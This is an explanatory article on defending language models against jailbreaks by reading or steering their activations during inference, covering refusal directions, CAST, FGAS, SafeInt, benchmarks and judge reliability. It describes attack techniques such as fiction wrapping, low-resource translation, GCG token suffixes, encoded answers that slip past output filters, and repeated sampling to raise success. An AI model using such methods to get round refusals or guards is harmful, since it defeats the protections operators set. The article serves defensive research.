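# Blocking jailbreaks by changing a model's activations during inference, and what serving engines allow

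## Where a defence can act between a prompt and its answer

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or instructions on making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make such a model produce the content anyway. The usual defences are further training, stricter instructions in the prompt, and a second model that checks the text. Another family of defences acts inside the model while it answers. Software reads the numbers that the model computes to produce each word, then changes them or stops the response based on them. This is called inference-time intervention, where "inference" means running a trained model. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

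### Inside the model

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. A layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, a small network called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, so that a layer amounts to

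new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update.

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

Each layer adds its output to a running sum that later layers take as input, so outside code can intervene by adding to the same sum. If an operator adds a vector at layer 15, it stays in the input to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

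Attention computes a query, a key and a value from each token's hidden state. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) gives the standard formula for one attention unit, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and the resulting weights, called attention scores, set how much each value contributes to the output.

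A model generates a response in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the rest one token at a time, with a pass through all the layers for each. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change between passes, so the software stores them in GPU memory (the KV cache) and does only the computation needed for the newest token. A defence can act during prefill, before the answer begins, but it can then use only the prompt. During decoding it can also use what the model has written so far, but it adds computation for every token. Changing the prompt's hidden states during prefill also affects decoding, because later layers use the altered states to compute the keys and values they cache.

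### Four places to defend

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which someone takes a harmful prompt that the model would refuse, transforms it, and submits the result. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original prompt. The definition refers to the original because the transformation may disguise the request beyond recognition. The attacker can wrap the request in fiction, translate it into a language that safety training barely covered, append a string of odd tokens found by automated search, or spread it over several innocent-looking turns. Most of the attacks in the survey need only the ordinary chat interface.

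The first place to put a defence is the model's weights, which developers can change by fine-tuning on examples of refusal or by rewarding refusals during reinforcement learning. The protection lasts and, as Xu and colleagues note, adds almost no overhead to each request. However, each model needs its own training run, which takes data, computing power and expertise. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) adds that a model trained this way may still fail on jailbreaks unlike those used in training.

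An operator who cannot retrain a model can write safety instructions into the prompt, which requires no change to the model or to the software that serves it. But the instructions sit in the same context as the attacker's text, as Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Security Modules*, and the attacker's text may override them. Their effectiveness also depends a good deal on their wording, according to *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026).

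Separate classifiers, often called guard models, check the text going in and coming out. Meta's Llama Guard is a common choice. A guard is independent of the model it protects and easy to update, but it receives only text, and an output guard can judge a response only after the model has written it. A jailbroken model can also help the attacker get past the filter by encoding its answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) cite this problem in *HarmBench* as a reason to combine filters with defences built into the model.

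The fourth place is the model's activations, the hidden states and other intermediate values of the computation. Zhang and colleagues describe the advantage as one of timing, because activations provide evidence about the computation behind a token before the token reaches the user. This evidence also comes from a pass that the model has to make anyway. However, it exists only for behaviours that the model represents in its activations, whereas an external guard adds a separate source of knowledge. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out anyone who only rents a model through an interface.

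These four can work together, and the boundaries between them are not always clear. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides the field into six stages. Xu and colleagues use five, and their category of defences that act during generation includes methods that change the probabilities used to pick the next token. Those methods are related to inference-time intervention but are not examples of it, because they don't change the hidden states.

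### Reading, writing, and writing on a condition

Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods that work on model internals to find out what a system for running them would have to support. They sort the methods by whether each one reads the model's intermediate values, writes new ones, or writes new ones only when some condition holds.

The standard tool for reading a hidden state h is a probe, a small classifier that returns a score. The simplest probe computes w·h + b, with w and b fitted on labelled examples, and compares the result with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. One of their policies runs the probes once, after the 64th generated token, and replaces the response with a fixed refusal if a score crosses its threshold. This policy doesn't change the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder, another reading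 tool, rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. Some features track a recognisable concept, and a rule can check the relevant ones.

Writing, or steering, replaces h with h + αv, where v is a fixed steering vector and α sets the strength of the push. If v is the refusal direction, the vector that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers, the push makes refusal more likely. An unconditional write applies the same push to harmless and harmful prompts. Blum and colleagues give the example of Single Direction, which Arditi and colleagues published in 2024 and which writes after the MLP in every layer.

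A conditional write changes the model's activations only if a test is met. In Blum and colleagues' implementation of Lee and colleagues' 2025 method, the software compares the hidden state at layer 12 with a condition vector. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. The test must come at an earlier layer than the write because both happen in a single pass, and Blum and colleagues' compiler rejects any program that gets the order wrong.

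*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls reading activations "passive programming" and writing them "active programming". When a probe wrongly flags a harmless request, the user loses one answer, while an unconditional write can slightly disturb every answer. With a conditional write, the damage to harmless requests depends on how often the test fires wrongly, and a jailbreak that the test misses is not steered at all.

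### Two rates and four benchmarks

Researchers evaluate a defence by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that yield a harmful response, and its false-refusal rate, the share of harmless test prompts that the system refuses. Both are needed, since a system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Xu and colleagues also use a relative measure, (a − b)/a, where a is the attack success rate without the defence and b the rate with it.

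Four collections of prompts supply most of the tests:

- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone, ranging from cybercrime to copyright violation.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has plain prompts and jailbreak-style prompts, with harmful and benign versions of both.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 forbidden prompts with checkable answers, and a grader that scores how useful a response would be to the attacker.
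- *XSTest* (2023) measures false refusals, with safe requests that resemble unsafe ones on the surface, such as how to blow up a balloon.

Papers that use the same benchmark may test different prompts from it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report results on 602 HarmBench prompts, the same set an earlier study used, and on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak.

### Who decides that a response is harmful

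When there are thousands of responses to label, a program usually does it. The crudest programs search for stock refusal phrases and count a jailbreak as successful if they find none. Others are classifiers fine-tuned for the task, or general language models given written scoring instructions.

The scoring method can decide how successful an attack appears. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translated the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored by keyword matching, the highest of the eight, but 2.7% when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria, the lowest. The researchers examined 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only turned the request back into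 English. For example, when asked for a letter of false accusations to someone's employer, the model paraphrased the request, neither refusing nor writing the letter.

Souly and colleagues designed their grader to avoid this failure. It gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the response is, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, keyword matching overrated the jailbreaks by 0.48 on that scale and their grader overrated them by 0.01.

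Later evidence casts more doubt on the judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had already marked as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The human labellers also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, so part of the disagreement may be about what "harmful" means. Still, strong attacks tend to produce borderline responses. *ShallowDefend* (2026) likewise found only moderate correlation between judges on individual samples.

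For a defence, the before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the absolute attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested their probe policy on 224 HarmBench prompts whose behaviours were not used to develop it. The policy cut the attack success rate from 36.2% to 2.2% as measured with Llama Guard 3, and from 50.1% to 8.4% as measured with the HarmBench classifier, apparently on the same prompts. Both relative cuts are large, about 94% and 83%, but the rates of harmful output that an operator would still face differ almost fourfold.

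Two further settings affect the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates during the test can shift the rate by up to 30% under keyword-style scoring, so they fixed it at 512. The number of attempts matters even more, which makes one answer per prompt a fairly mild test of a defence. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance grows to about 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. Their language-model judge rated no answers harmful when they sampled one per request, but found a harmful answer for half of the requests when they sampled 100.

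Inference-time interventions raise two questions: whether and how much they block jailbreaks, and at what rate of false refusals; and whether serving engines can run them at scale without losing speed. Companies serve models through engines such as vLLM and SGLang. These engines gain speed by replaying recorded GPU work without the Python code where researchers usually attach their interventions. They also combine many users' requests in one constantly changing batch. Ko and colleagues report that vLLM on its own provides no way to read or modify the internal states these defences depend on.

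## Steering every response towards refusal

The simplest write intervention adds the refusal direction to the hidden states of every request, whether harmless or harmful. It requires a few hundred example prompts, no training, and one vector addition per token during inference. Because the vector never changes, an operator can fold it into the model's weights.

### Finding the direction

To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and records the hidden state at one layer and one token position. The average of these vectors is μ. A set of harmless prompts gives a second average, ν. The difference

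d = μ − ν

points from the typical harmless state to the typical harmful one. Topic, length and wording vary within both sets and mostly average out, which leaves whatever sets the two apart. Since the model usually refuses the first set and answers the second, d also points from answering to refusing. Dividing d by its length gives a vector r of length 1, and the steering update becomes

h′ = h + αr

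where α is the distance by which the operator moves each hidden state.

The method goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, who applied it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) to 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens that the chat format places between the user's request and the model's answer. Attention can draw on the whole request there, and these tokens are the same for every prompt, so a difference between the averages cannot come from the tokens themselves.

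This gave one candidate vector for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues used a further 32 prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing little else. They then gave the models 100 harmless instructions and added the vector at every token position in the layer it came from. The models refused instructions they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined because yoga could be dangerous. The models also depended on the same direction to refuse harmful requests, which led to the claim in the paper's title. Arditi and colleagues were studying how refusal works and how fragile it is, and others applied the technique as a defence.

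### Layer, position and strength

Changing the activations near the first layer intervenes before the model has combined the words of the request into a representation of its intent, while changing them near the last leaves few layers to process the change. Researchers usually test the layers one by one on held-out prompts, and the best layer tends to be near the middle. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, chose layer 20 for Gemma-2-9B, 16 for Llama-3-8B and 14 for Qwen-7B.

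Their strengths for the same three models were 100, 2.5 and 15. These numbers don't show which model is harder to steer, because hidden states differ in size from model to model and α is measured on that scale. Arditi and colleagues avoided choosing α by adding d itself, which moves a state by the full distance between the two averages. Joad and colleagues describe testing a handful of values and picking the smallest α that makes the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping false refusals under a set limit.

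The operator can also steer during the prompt only, the answer only, or both. Joad and colleagues compared these options, and also tried steering at every second or third generated token, using directions built from sparse autoencoder features. Steering more often allowed a smaller α, but the relation between wanted and unwanted refusals hardly changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of several thousand, and harmful prompts averaged μ = (5, 3) and harmless ones ν = (1, 0). The difference d = μ − ν is then (4, 3), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is r = d/5 = (0.8, 0.6). A prompt with hidden state h has a score of r·h along this direction, which is 5.8 for the harmful average and 0.8 for the harmless one. Assume the model refuses whenever the score exceeds the midpoint, 3.3.

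A jailbreak that wraps a harmful request in a story produces the state (2, 0.5), which scores 1.9, so the model answers. A programmer's question about how to kill a Python process produces the state (1.5, 1.5) because of its violent verb. It scores 2.1, and the model also answers. Steering with α = 1.5 moves the two states to (3.2, 1.4) and (2.7, 2.4) and raises their scores to 3.4 and 3.6, so the model refuses both requests.

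No other α does better. Because r has length 1,

r·(h + αr) = r·h + α

and every score rises by exactly α. This is the same as lowering the threshold for refusal, here from 3.3 to 1.8, and it leaves the order of the prompts as it was. Catching the jailbreak takes an α above 1.4, but the Python question goes over at 1.2. A plain request for a recipe, sitting at the harmless average, survives until α passes 2.5.

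In real models, the layers after the write respond nonlinearly, and *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reported in 2024 that the effect of a single vector varied greatly between inputs. Two prompts with the same score may therefore need different values of α, so using one α for every prompt works less well than the example suggests.

### One direction or many

Later work has mostly rejected the idea that refusal is a single direction, at least as a description of the model's internals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the challenges. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation to search for refusal directions and found cones of them, each able to control refusal. The same year, Zhao and colleagues separated two directions that the difference of means mixes, one for harmfulness at the end of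 the user's instruction and one for refusal at the tokens that follow. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marks the request as harmful.

Joad and colleagues extended the question from safety to other kinds of refusal. They derived a direction from each of 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests for unqualified professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Directions derived from different samples of the same kind of prompt had a similarity of 0.95 or more. Directions from different kinds of prompt typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0.

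For a defender, though, the 11 directions did much the same job. The team steered Gemma-2-9B along each of them on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 that it should answer. Two of the directions gave these results:

| α | Safety direction: refused correctly | Safety direction: refused falsely | "Incomplete question" direction: refused correctly | "Incomplete question" direction: refused falsely |
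|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 94% | 20% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 94% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Steering along the second direction also makes the model refuse, but it has to be stronger. The wording of the refusals differs between directions. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model steered along the "incomplete question" direction replied that it did not understand. When steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, it replied that as an AI it was not capable of stealing. A possible explanation came from analysis with sparse autoencoders, which found that the 11 directions draw largely on one shared core of features, with a tail of others that affect style and subject.

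So steering along one direction is enough to make a model refuse. In the table, raising the strength along the safety direction from 10 to 60 increases correct refusals by five percentage points and false refusals by 74. The test set is deliberately hard, since the unsteered model gets half of each group wrong. It is puzzling that false refusals fall from 50% without steering to 25% at the weakest setting, because a push towards refusal should not reduce them. The rise from one strength to the next is therefore better evidence than any comparison with the unsteered model. Joad and colleagues consider such interventions too coarse to be a principled safety mechanism.

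### What it blocks and what it breaks

In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) tested two published defences that steer every request. Jailbreak Antidote pushes hidden states towards safety, and Surgical first adjusts the steering vector to reduce false refusals. They ran five kinds of jailbreak against three recent small models. They also counted how many safe XSTest prompts each model still answered and how many school-level maths word problems from GSM8K it solved. In the table, attack success is the share of jailbreak prompts that got neither a refusal nor a safe response.

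| Model | Steering | Attack success | Safe prompts answered | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini | none | 33.6% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 15.0% | 72.8% | 85.0% |
| | Surgical | 13.6% | 45.2% | 84.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | none | 56.0% | 97.2% | 84.7% |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 10.4% | 95.2% | 16.7% |
| | Surgical | 25.0% | 86.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 56.0% | 95.2% | 91.3% |
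| | Jailbreak Antidote | 8.8% | 86.4% | 35.7% |
| | Surgical | 38.0% | 82.4% | 90.3% |

Every row with steering shows fewer successful attacks than the row without, but worse results on at least one other measure. On Phi4-mini, Surgical barely reduces performance on mathematics, but the model refuses or mishandles more than half of the safe prompts. On Gemma3-4B, the model loses most of its ability to do arithmetic under Jailbreak Antidote, though its handling of safe prompts hardly changes. An operator who checked only for false refusals would miss this loss.

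In a real model, a push large enough to stop a jailbreak can also spoil calculations that have nothing to do with refusal, because later layers use the same hidden state for everything else they compute. This second kind of damage does not appear in the worked example, where steering does no harm to prompts that stay below the threshold. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found early on that amplifying the features behind refusal made a model more robust to jailbreaks, even those spread over several turns, but lowered its scores on several benchmarks of safe questions with no apparent link to refusal.

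These figures need some caution because Luo and colleagues were comparing the two defences with their own method, which steers only when a prompt looks harmful, and had less reason to find the best settings for the other two. They attribute the weaker results to developers having to steer every response weakly to spare harmless requests, which lets jailbreaks through. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which also proposes a competing method, gives the same explanation. In its tests, adding the refusal vector directly protected better against jailbreaks than published methods that limited their steering to preserve usefulness.

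### Vectors added for other purposes

Operators also steer models for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, such as to make them refuse fewer harmless questions or to keep their output in a fixed format. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether this weakens safety even if the attacker cannot see or change the steering vector. They made two vectors from harmless data, one for compliance and one for output in JSON, a structured format that software can read. They computed the JSON vector as the average difference between hidden states with and without an instruction to use JSON.

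As intended, the compliance vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. On HarmBench's 400 text-only requests, given without a jailbreak, the compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B. Under an automated attack that rewrites its prompts in response to the model's answers, Llama-2-7B's share of harmful answers rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to 88.75% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but they were tested on only 50 requests, where a four-point rise means two more harmful answers.

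A compliance vector weakens refusal, as expected, but so does a JSON vector. Xiong and colleagues attribute the JSON vector's effect to the way answers begin. Refusals tend to open with an apology, and a vector that favours an opening bracket makes an apology less likely, whatever the request. Once a model has started to comply, it tends to continue. They found that the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens.

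They also give an explanation based on hidden states, which is the worked example in reverse. If the model refuses when a score w·h is high enough, adding αv changes the score by α(w·v), and a negative product makes harmful prompts look more harmless. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. In a late layer, about 60% of the steered harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side of a boundary, but the team drew that boundary on a two-dimensional projection that does not preserve distances.

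Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the geometry better in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They applied vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, at several strengths, to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. With plain harmful requests, attack success usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With two simple jailbreak templates, it rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait. A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of the effect. Steering towards sycophancy made the models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak.

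The angle between a vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect far better. Under one of the templates, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction helped the attacker, while those that pointed along it hindered the attacker. The team tested only one of the latter on harmless prompts, and it sharply increased false refusals.

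The overlap does not seem to be the whole cause. When Li and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part that lay along the refusal direction, the average disturbance in the five larger models shrank by only about 15% to 25%. They suggest that the vectors also affect other directions involved in refusal, or that later layers rebuild the part that was removed. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, even though a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, and so would barely overlap with the refusal direction.

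A newer repair works better by learning which direction to subtract from the steering vector. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) searches for the single direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful prompts, while keeping most of the vector's intended effect and not raising false refusals above the unsteered model's level. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering had raised average attack success from 9.0% to 26.8%. Subtracting the ordinary refusal direction lowered it to 18.8%, and subtracting the learned one lowered it to 7.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering had raised it from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the two subtractions lowered it to 10.8% and 2.3% respectively. Some of the attack templates in the test were also used in the search, which makes the averages look better, though the test included three further attacks that were not used in the search.

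The usual checks may miss a loss of robustness to jailbreaks. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The steered models stayed fluent, kept nearly all of their scores on knowledge and mathematics, and still refused ordinary harmful requests. But their robustness to jailbreaks fell in all four models. The worst affected was an eight-billion-parameter Llama, where it fell by 35% to 55%.

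An operator who steers towards refusal and also steers for format adds both vectors to the same activations, and one can undo the effect of the other. In the worked example, a formatting vector that lowered every score by 1.0 would bring the steered jailbreak's score from 3.4 back to 2.4, and the model would answer it again. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch and repeat their attack tests whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes.

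## Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Conditional steering applies the refusal vector only to prompts that a test flags as harmful, so an operator can use a strong vector without affecting every request. A harmless prompt that isn't flagged gets the answer the unsteered model would have given.

How well this works depends mostly on two shares: f, the share of harmless prompts that set off the test, and d, the share of jailbreaks that do. Suppose the model refuses a share b of the harmless prompts it leaves unsteered and a share s of those it steers. Then

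false-refusal rate = (1 − f)b + fs

and, if a is the success rate of the jailbreaks that the test misses and a′ that of the ones it catches,

attack success rate = (1 − d)a + da′.

If steering is so strong that the model refuses every harmless prompt it is applied to (s = 100%), steering every prompt gives a false-refusal rate of 100%. Steering only when a test fires lowers that rate to 4.9%, if the test fires on 3% of harmless prompts and the model refuses 2% of them without steering (b = 2%). If the same test catches 95% of jailbreaks, and jailbreaks succeed 60% of the time without steering (a) and 2% with it (a′), the attack success rate is also 4.9%. The actual attack success rate may be higher, because the jailbreaks the test misses are probably the best disguised and may succeed more often than average.

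### How CAST works

The best-known method of this kind is conditional activation steering (CAST), from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025). CAST uses a condition vector c alongside the usual refusal vector v, and the software uses c to decide whether to steer. An operator can choose what c detects, and Lee and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses any request about hate speech or adult content.

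Both vectors come from contrasting examples. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of the side effects of such interventions, derives the refusal vector from 100 harmless prompts and 100 pairs of endings. Each pair has one ending that refuses and one that complies. The software records activations over the endings only. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, then gives the vector that separates refusing from complying. The condition vector comes from the activations of all the tokens in pairs of safe and unsafe prompts.

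The operator must also choose the layer for the test, the threshold θ, and whether the test fires above or below it. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, searches only the first 15 layers, or the first half of a shallower model, because Lee and colleagues found the most reliable signals there. It keeps the combination with the highest F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and R is the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. A good F1 score on training prompts can still mean many false alarms in use, since harmful requests are probably much rarer in real traffic. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a test with d = 95% and f = 3% steers about three harmless prompts for every harmful one.

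When a request arrives, the software does the following:

1. During prefill, it reads the hidden state h at the condition layer and computes its cosine similarity to c, which is h·c divided by the product of their lengths.
2. It compares the result with θ.
3. If the test fires, it adds αv to the hidden states at several later layers.
4. It goes on adding αv at those layers in every later pass, so the push affects each token of the answer.

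The software runs the test only during prefill, to save computation. If a prompt passes, the software doesn't steer the answer, even if the model begins to write something harmful.

### One jailbreak and one harmless question

In the previous section's worked example, the model refused any prompt that scored above 3.3. A disguised jailbreak scored 1.9, and a question about how to kill a Python process scored 2.1. Any steering strong enough to make the model refuse the jailbreak also made it refuse the question.

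CAST can separate them because it takes a second measurement at an earlier layer. Suppose the condition vector there is c = (0, 1) and the threshold is 0.7. The jailbreak's hidden state at this layer is (3, 4), which has length 5, so its similarity to c is 4/5 = 0.8. This is above the threshold, so CAST steers the model. The Python question's state is (4, 3), with a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, so CAST doesn't steer.

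At the later layer, the software adds the refusal direction r = (0.8, 0.6) to the jailbreak's state with α = 3. The state moves from (2, 0.5) to (4.4, 2.3), its score rises from 1.9 to 4.9, and the model refuses. The Python question's score stays at 2.1, and the model answers it. Without a condition, steering with α = 3 would have made the model refuse even a plain request for a recipe.

The example also shows how the method can fail. A second jailbreak with an early state of (4, 3) would get no push. A harmless maths problem might have the state (5, 12), which has length 13 and a similarity to c of 0.92. The operator chose c and θ using other kinds of prompts, and this problem's similarity happens to be above θ, so it would get a push.

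### When the condition fires on harmless prompts

CAST appears to have this trouble with maths. Luo and colleagues compared it with SCANS, another conditional method, and their own FGAS, using the same models and five kinds of jailbreak as in their tests of unconditional steering. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful behaviours. The last column of the table shows AlpacaEval scores, which measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older model.

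| Model | Steering | Attack success | Safe prompts answered | Maths problems solved | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini | none | 33.6% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |
| | CAST | 2.4% | 78.8% | 89.0% | 64.5% |
| | SCANS | 32.4% | 69.6% | 89.3% | 74.5% |
| | FGAS | 2.2% | 86.0% | 89.7% | 83.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | none | 56.0% | 97.2% | 84.7% | 90.5% |
| | CAST | 1.4% | 95.6% | 24.7% | 66.0% |
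| | SCANS | 19.4% | 78.4% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| | FGAS | 2.6% | 96.4% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 56.0% | 95.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| | CAST | 7.8% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| | SCANS | 40.4% | 42.0% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| | FGAS | 2.0% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 91.0% |

CAST blocks far more jailbreaks than either unconditional method on Phi4-mini and Gemma3-4B, and slightly more on Qwen3-8B. However, Gemma3-4B loses most of its ability at maths, with its score falling by 60 percentage points. The models always picked the most likely next token, so a prompt that didn't set off CAST's test should have received the same answer as without CAST. The fall therefore means that CAST steered at least 60% of the maths problems. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a model with CAST refuses to work out how many grams of crisps fit into a daily calorie target, on the grounds that the question concerns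 food that could cause harm.

*AlphaSteer* reports an even worse result. With CAST applied, every model tested solved 0% of the problems in two maths benchmarks. In a plot of the similarity scores for Llama-3.1-8B, most of the maths problems fell in the region that triggers refusal.

Both papers propose rivals to CAST, but Lee and colleagues themselves warn that it is highly sensitive to its settings. That may be why Phi4-mini lost almost none of its maths performance in one study, while every model lost all of it in the other. An operator could probably avoid the worst losses by including maths, code and other everyday tasks among the harmless examples when choosing the threshold. This would not protect kinds of prompt that the operator hadn't thought of.

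Models steered with SCANS get the same maths scores as unsteered ones, which suggests that its test never triggers steering on maths questions. The test does seem to trigger steering on safe questions with dangerous-sounding words, since Qwen3-8B answers only 42% of them, and it misses most of the jailbreaks on Phi4-mini.

### Reading a cleaner signal

Luo and colleagues blame these errors on what the test reads. CAST uses the residual stream, which mixes everything that earlier layers and earlier tokens have contributed. FGAS reads only the update that one layer's MLP adds. They rely on an interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which its output is

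f = Σⱼ vⱼσ(kⱼ·x),

where x is the input, σ is a nonlinear function, and each "key" kⱼ matches some pattern and brings in an associated "value" vⱼ. A jailbreak changes the wording of a request but usually keeps its subject, so it should match many of the same keys as the plain request.

The software averages the MLP's output at one layer over all tokens of the prompt and reduces it to 96 numbers with PCA. It then computes the cosine similarity of this summary to the average harmful prompt and to the average harmless one. If the similarity to the harmful average is higher by at least a set threshold, the software adds the refusal vector at one or more later layers. In Phi4-mini and Qwen3-8B, it takes the MLP's output from layer 16 and adds the vector at layer 21. In Gemma3-4B, it takes the output from layer 22 and adds the vector at layers 23, 26 and 29.

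Luo and colleagues built the two averages from 505 plain harmful requests and 505 harmless ones, so they used none of the five jailbreak methods in building the test. Some of the harmful requests came from a collection that overlaps with JailbreakBench. The team removed exact matches, but near-duplicates may have remained.

In the table, FGAS stops about as many jailbreaks as CAST on two models and more on the third, and it loses at most 4.5 percentage points on any harmless task. When the team applied the test to the residual stream instead, changing nothing else, both protection and usefulness fell, which supports their explanation. When they raised the strength of the push on Qwen3-8B from zero to well above their chosen setting, performance on harmless tasks hardly fell. A weak push stopped requests hidden in code, but requests rewritten as logical formulas needed one at least twice as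 strong. All the prompts were in English, and none of the attacks spread a request over several turns.

### Making a jailbreak look like a plain harmful request

A safety-trained model already refuses most undisguised harmful requests. Three defences use this ability by trying to undo the jailbreak's effect on the hidden state, so that the model itself detects that the request is harmful and refuses it.

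In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a classifier at each layer of four models to tell harmless prompts, plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks apart. The training jailbreaks came from GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes it comply. From about the tenth layer on, the classifiers recognised more than 95% of new GCG jailbreaks. They also recognised most jailbreaks from two quite different attacks: AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, and DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction. This test contained only jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers would mistake a harmless prompt for one.

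SafeInt reads and rewrites the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 12. The update is

h′ = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh).

The rows of U pick out a few directions, and Uh gives the state's current coordinates along them. The intervention replaces these with new coordinates, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Suppose there are only two dimensions and U picks out the first. If training sets W to (1, 2) and b to 0, a harmless state of (1.5, 0) keeps its first coordinate, since 1.5 + 2 × 0 = 1.5. A jailbreak state of (2, 1.5) has its first coordinate changed from 2 to 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 5. The size of the change depends on the state, and the method needs no threshold.

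Wu and colleagues trained U, W and b with the model's own weights frozen. Training rewarded changes that made jailbreaks resemble plain harmful prompts in later layers, and penalised any change to harmless prompts or undisguised harmful ones. Without the penalty, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell from 5.09 to 4.09, and more jailbreaks succeeded. *AlphaSteer* has a similar aim. According to Luo and colleagues, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that has almost no effect on harmless prompts but pushes harmful ones towards refusal. They argue that this method depends too heavily on examples of known attacks.

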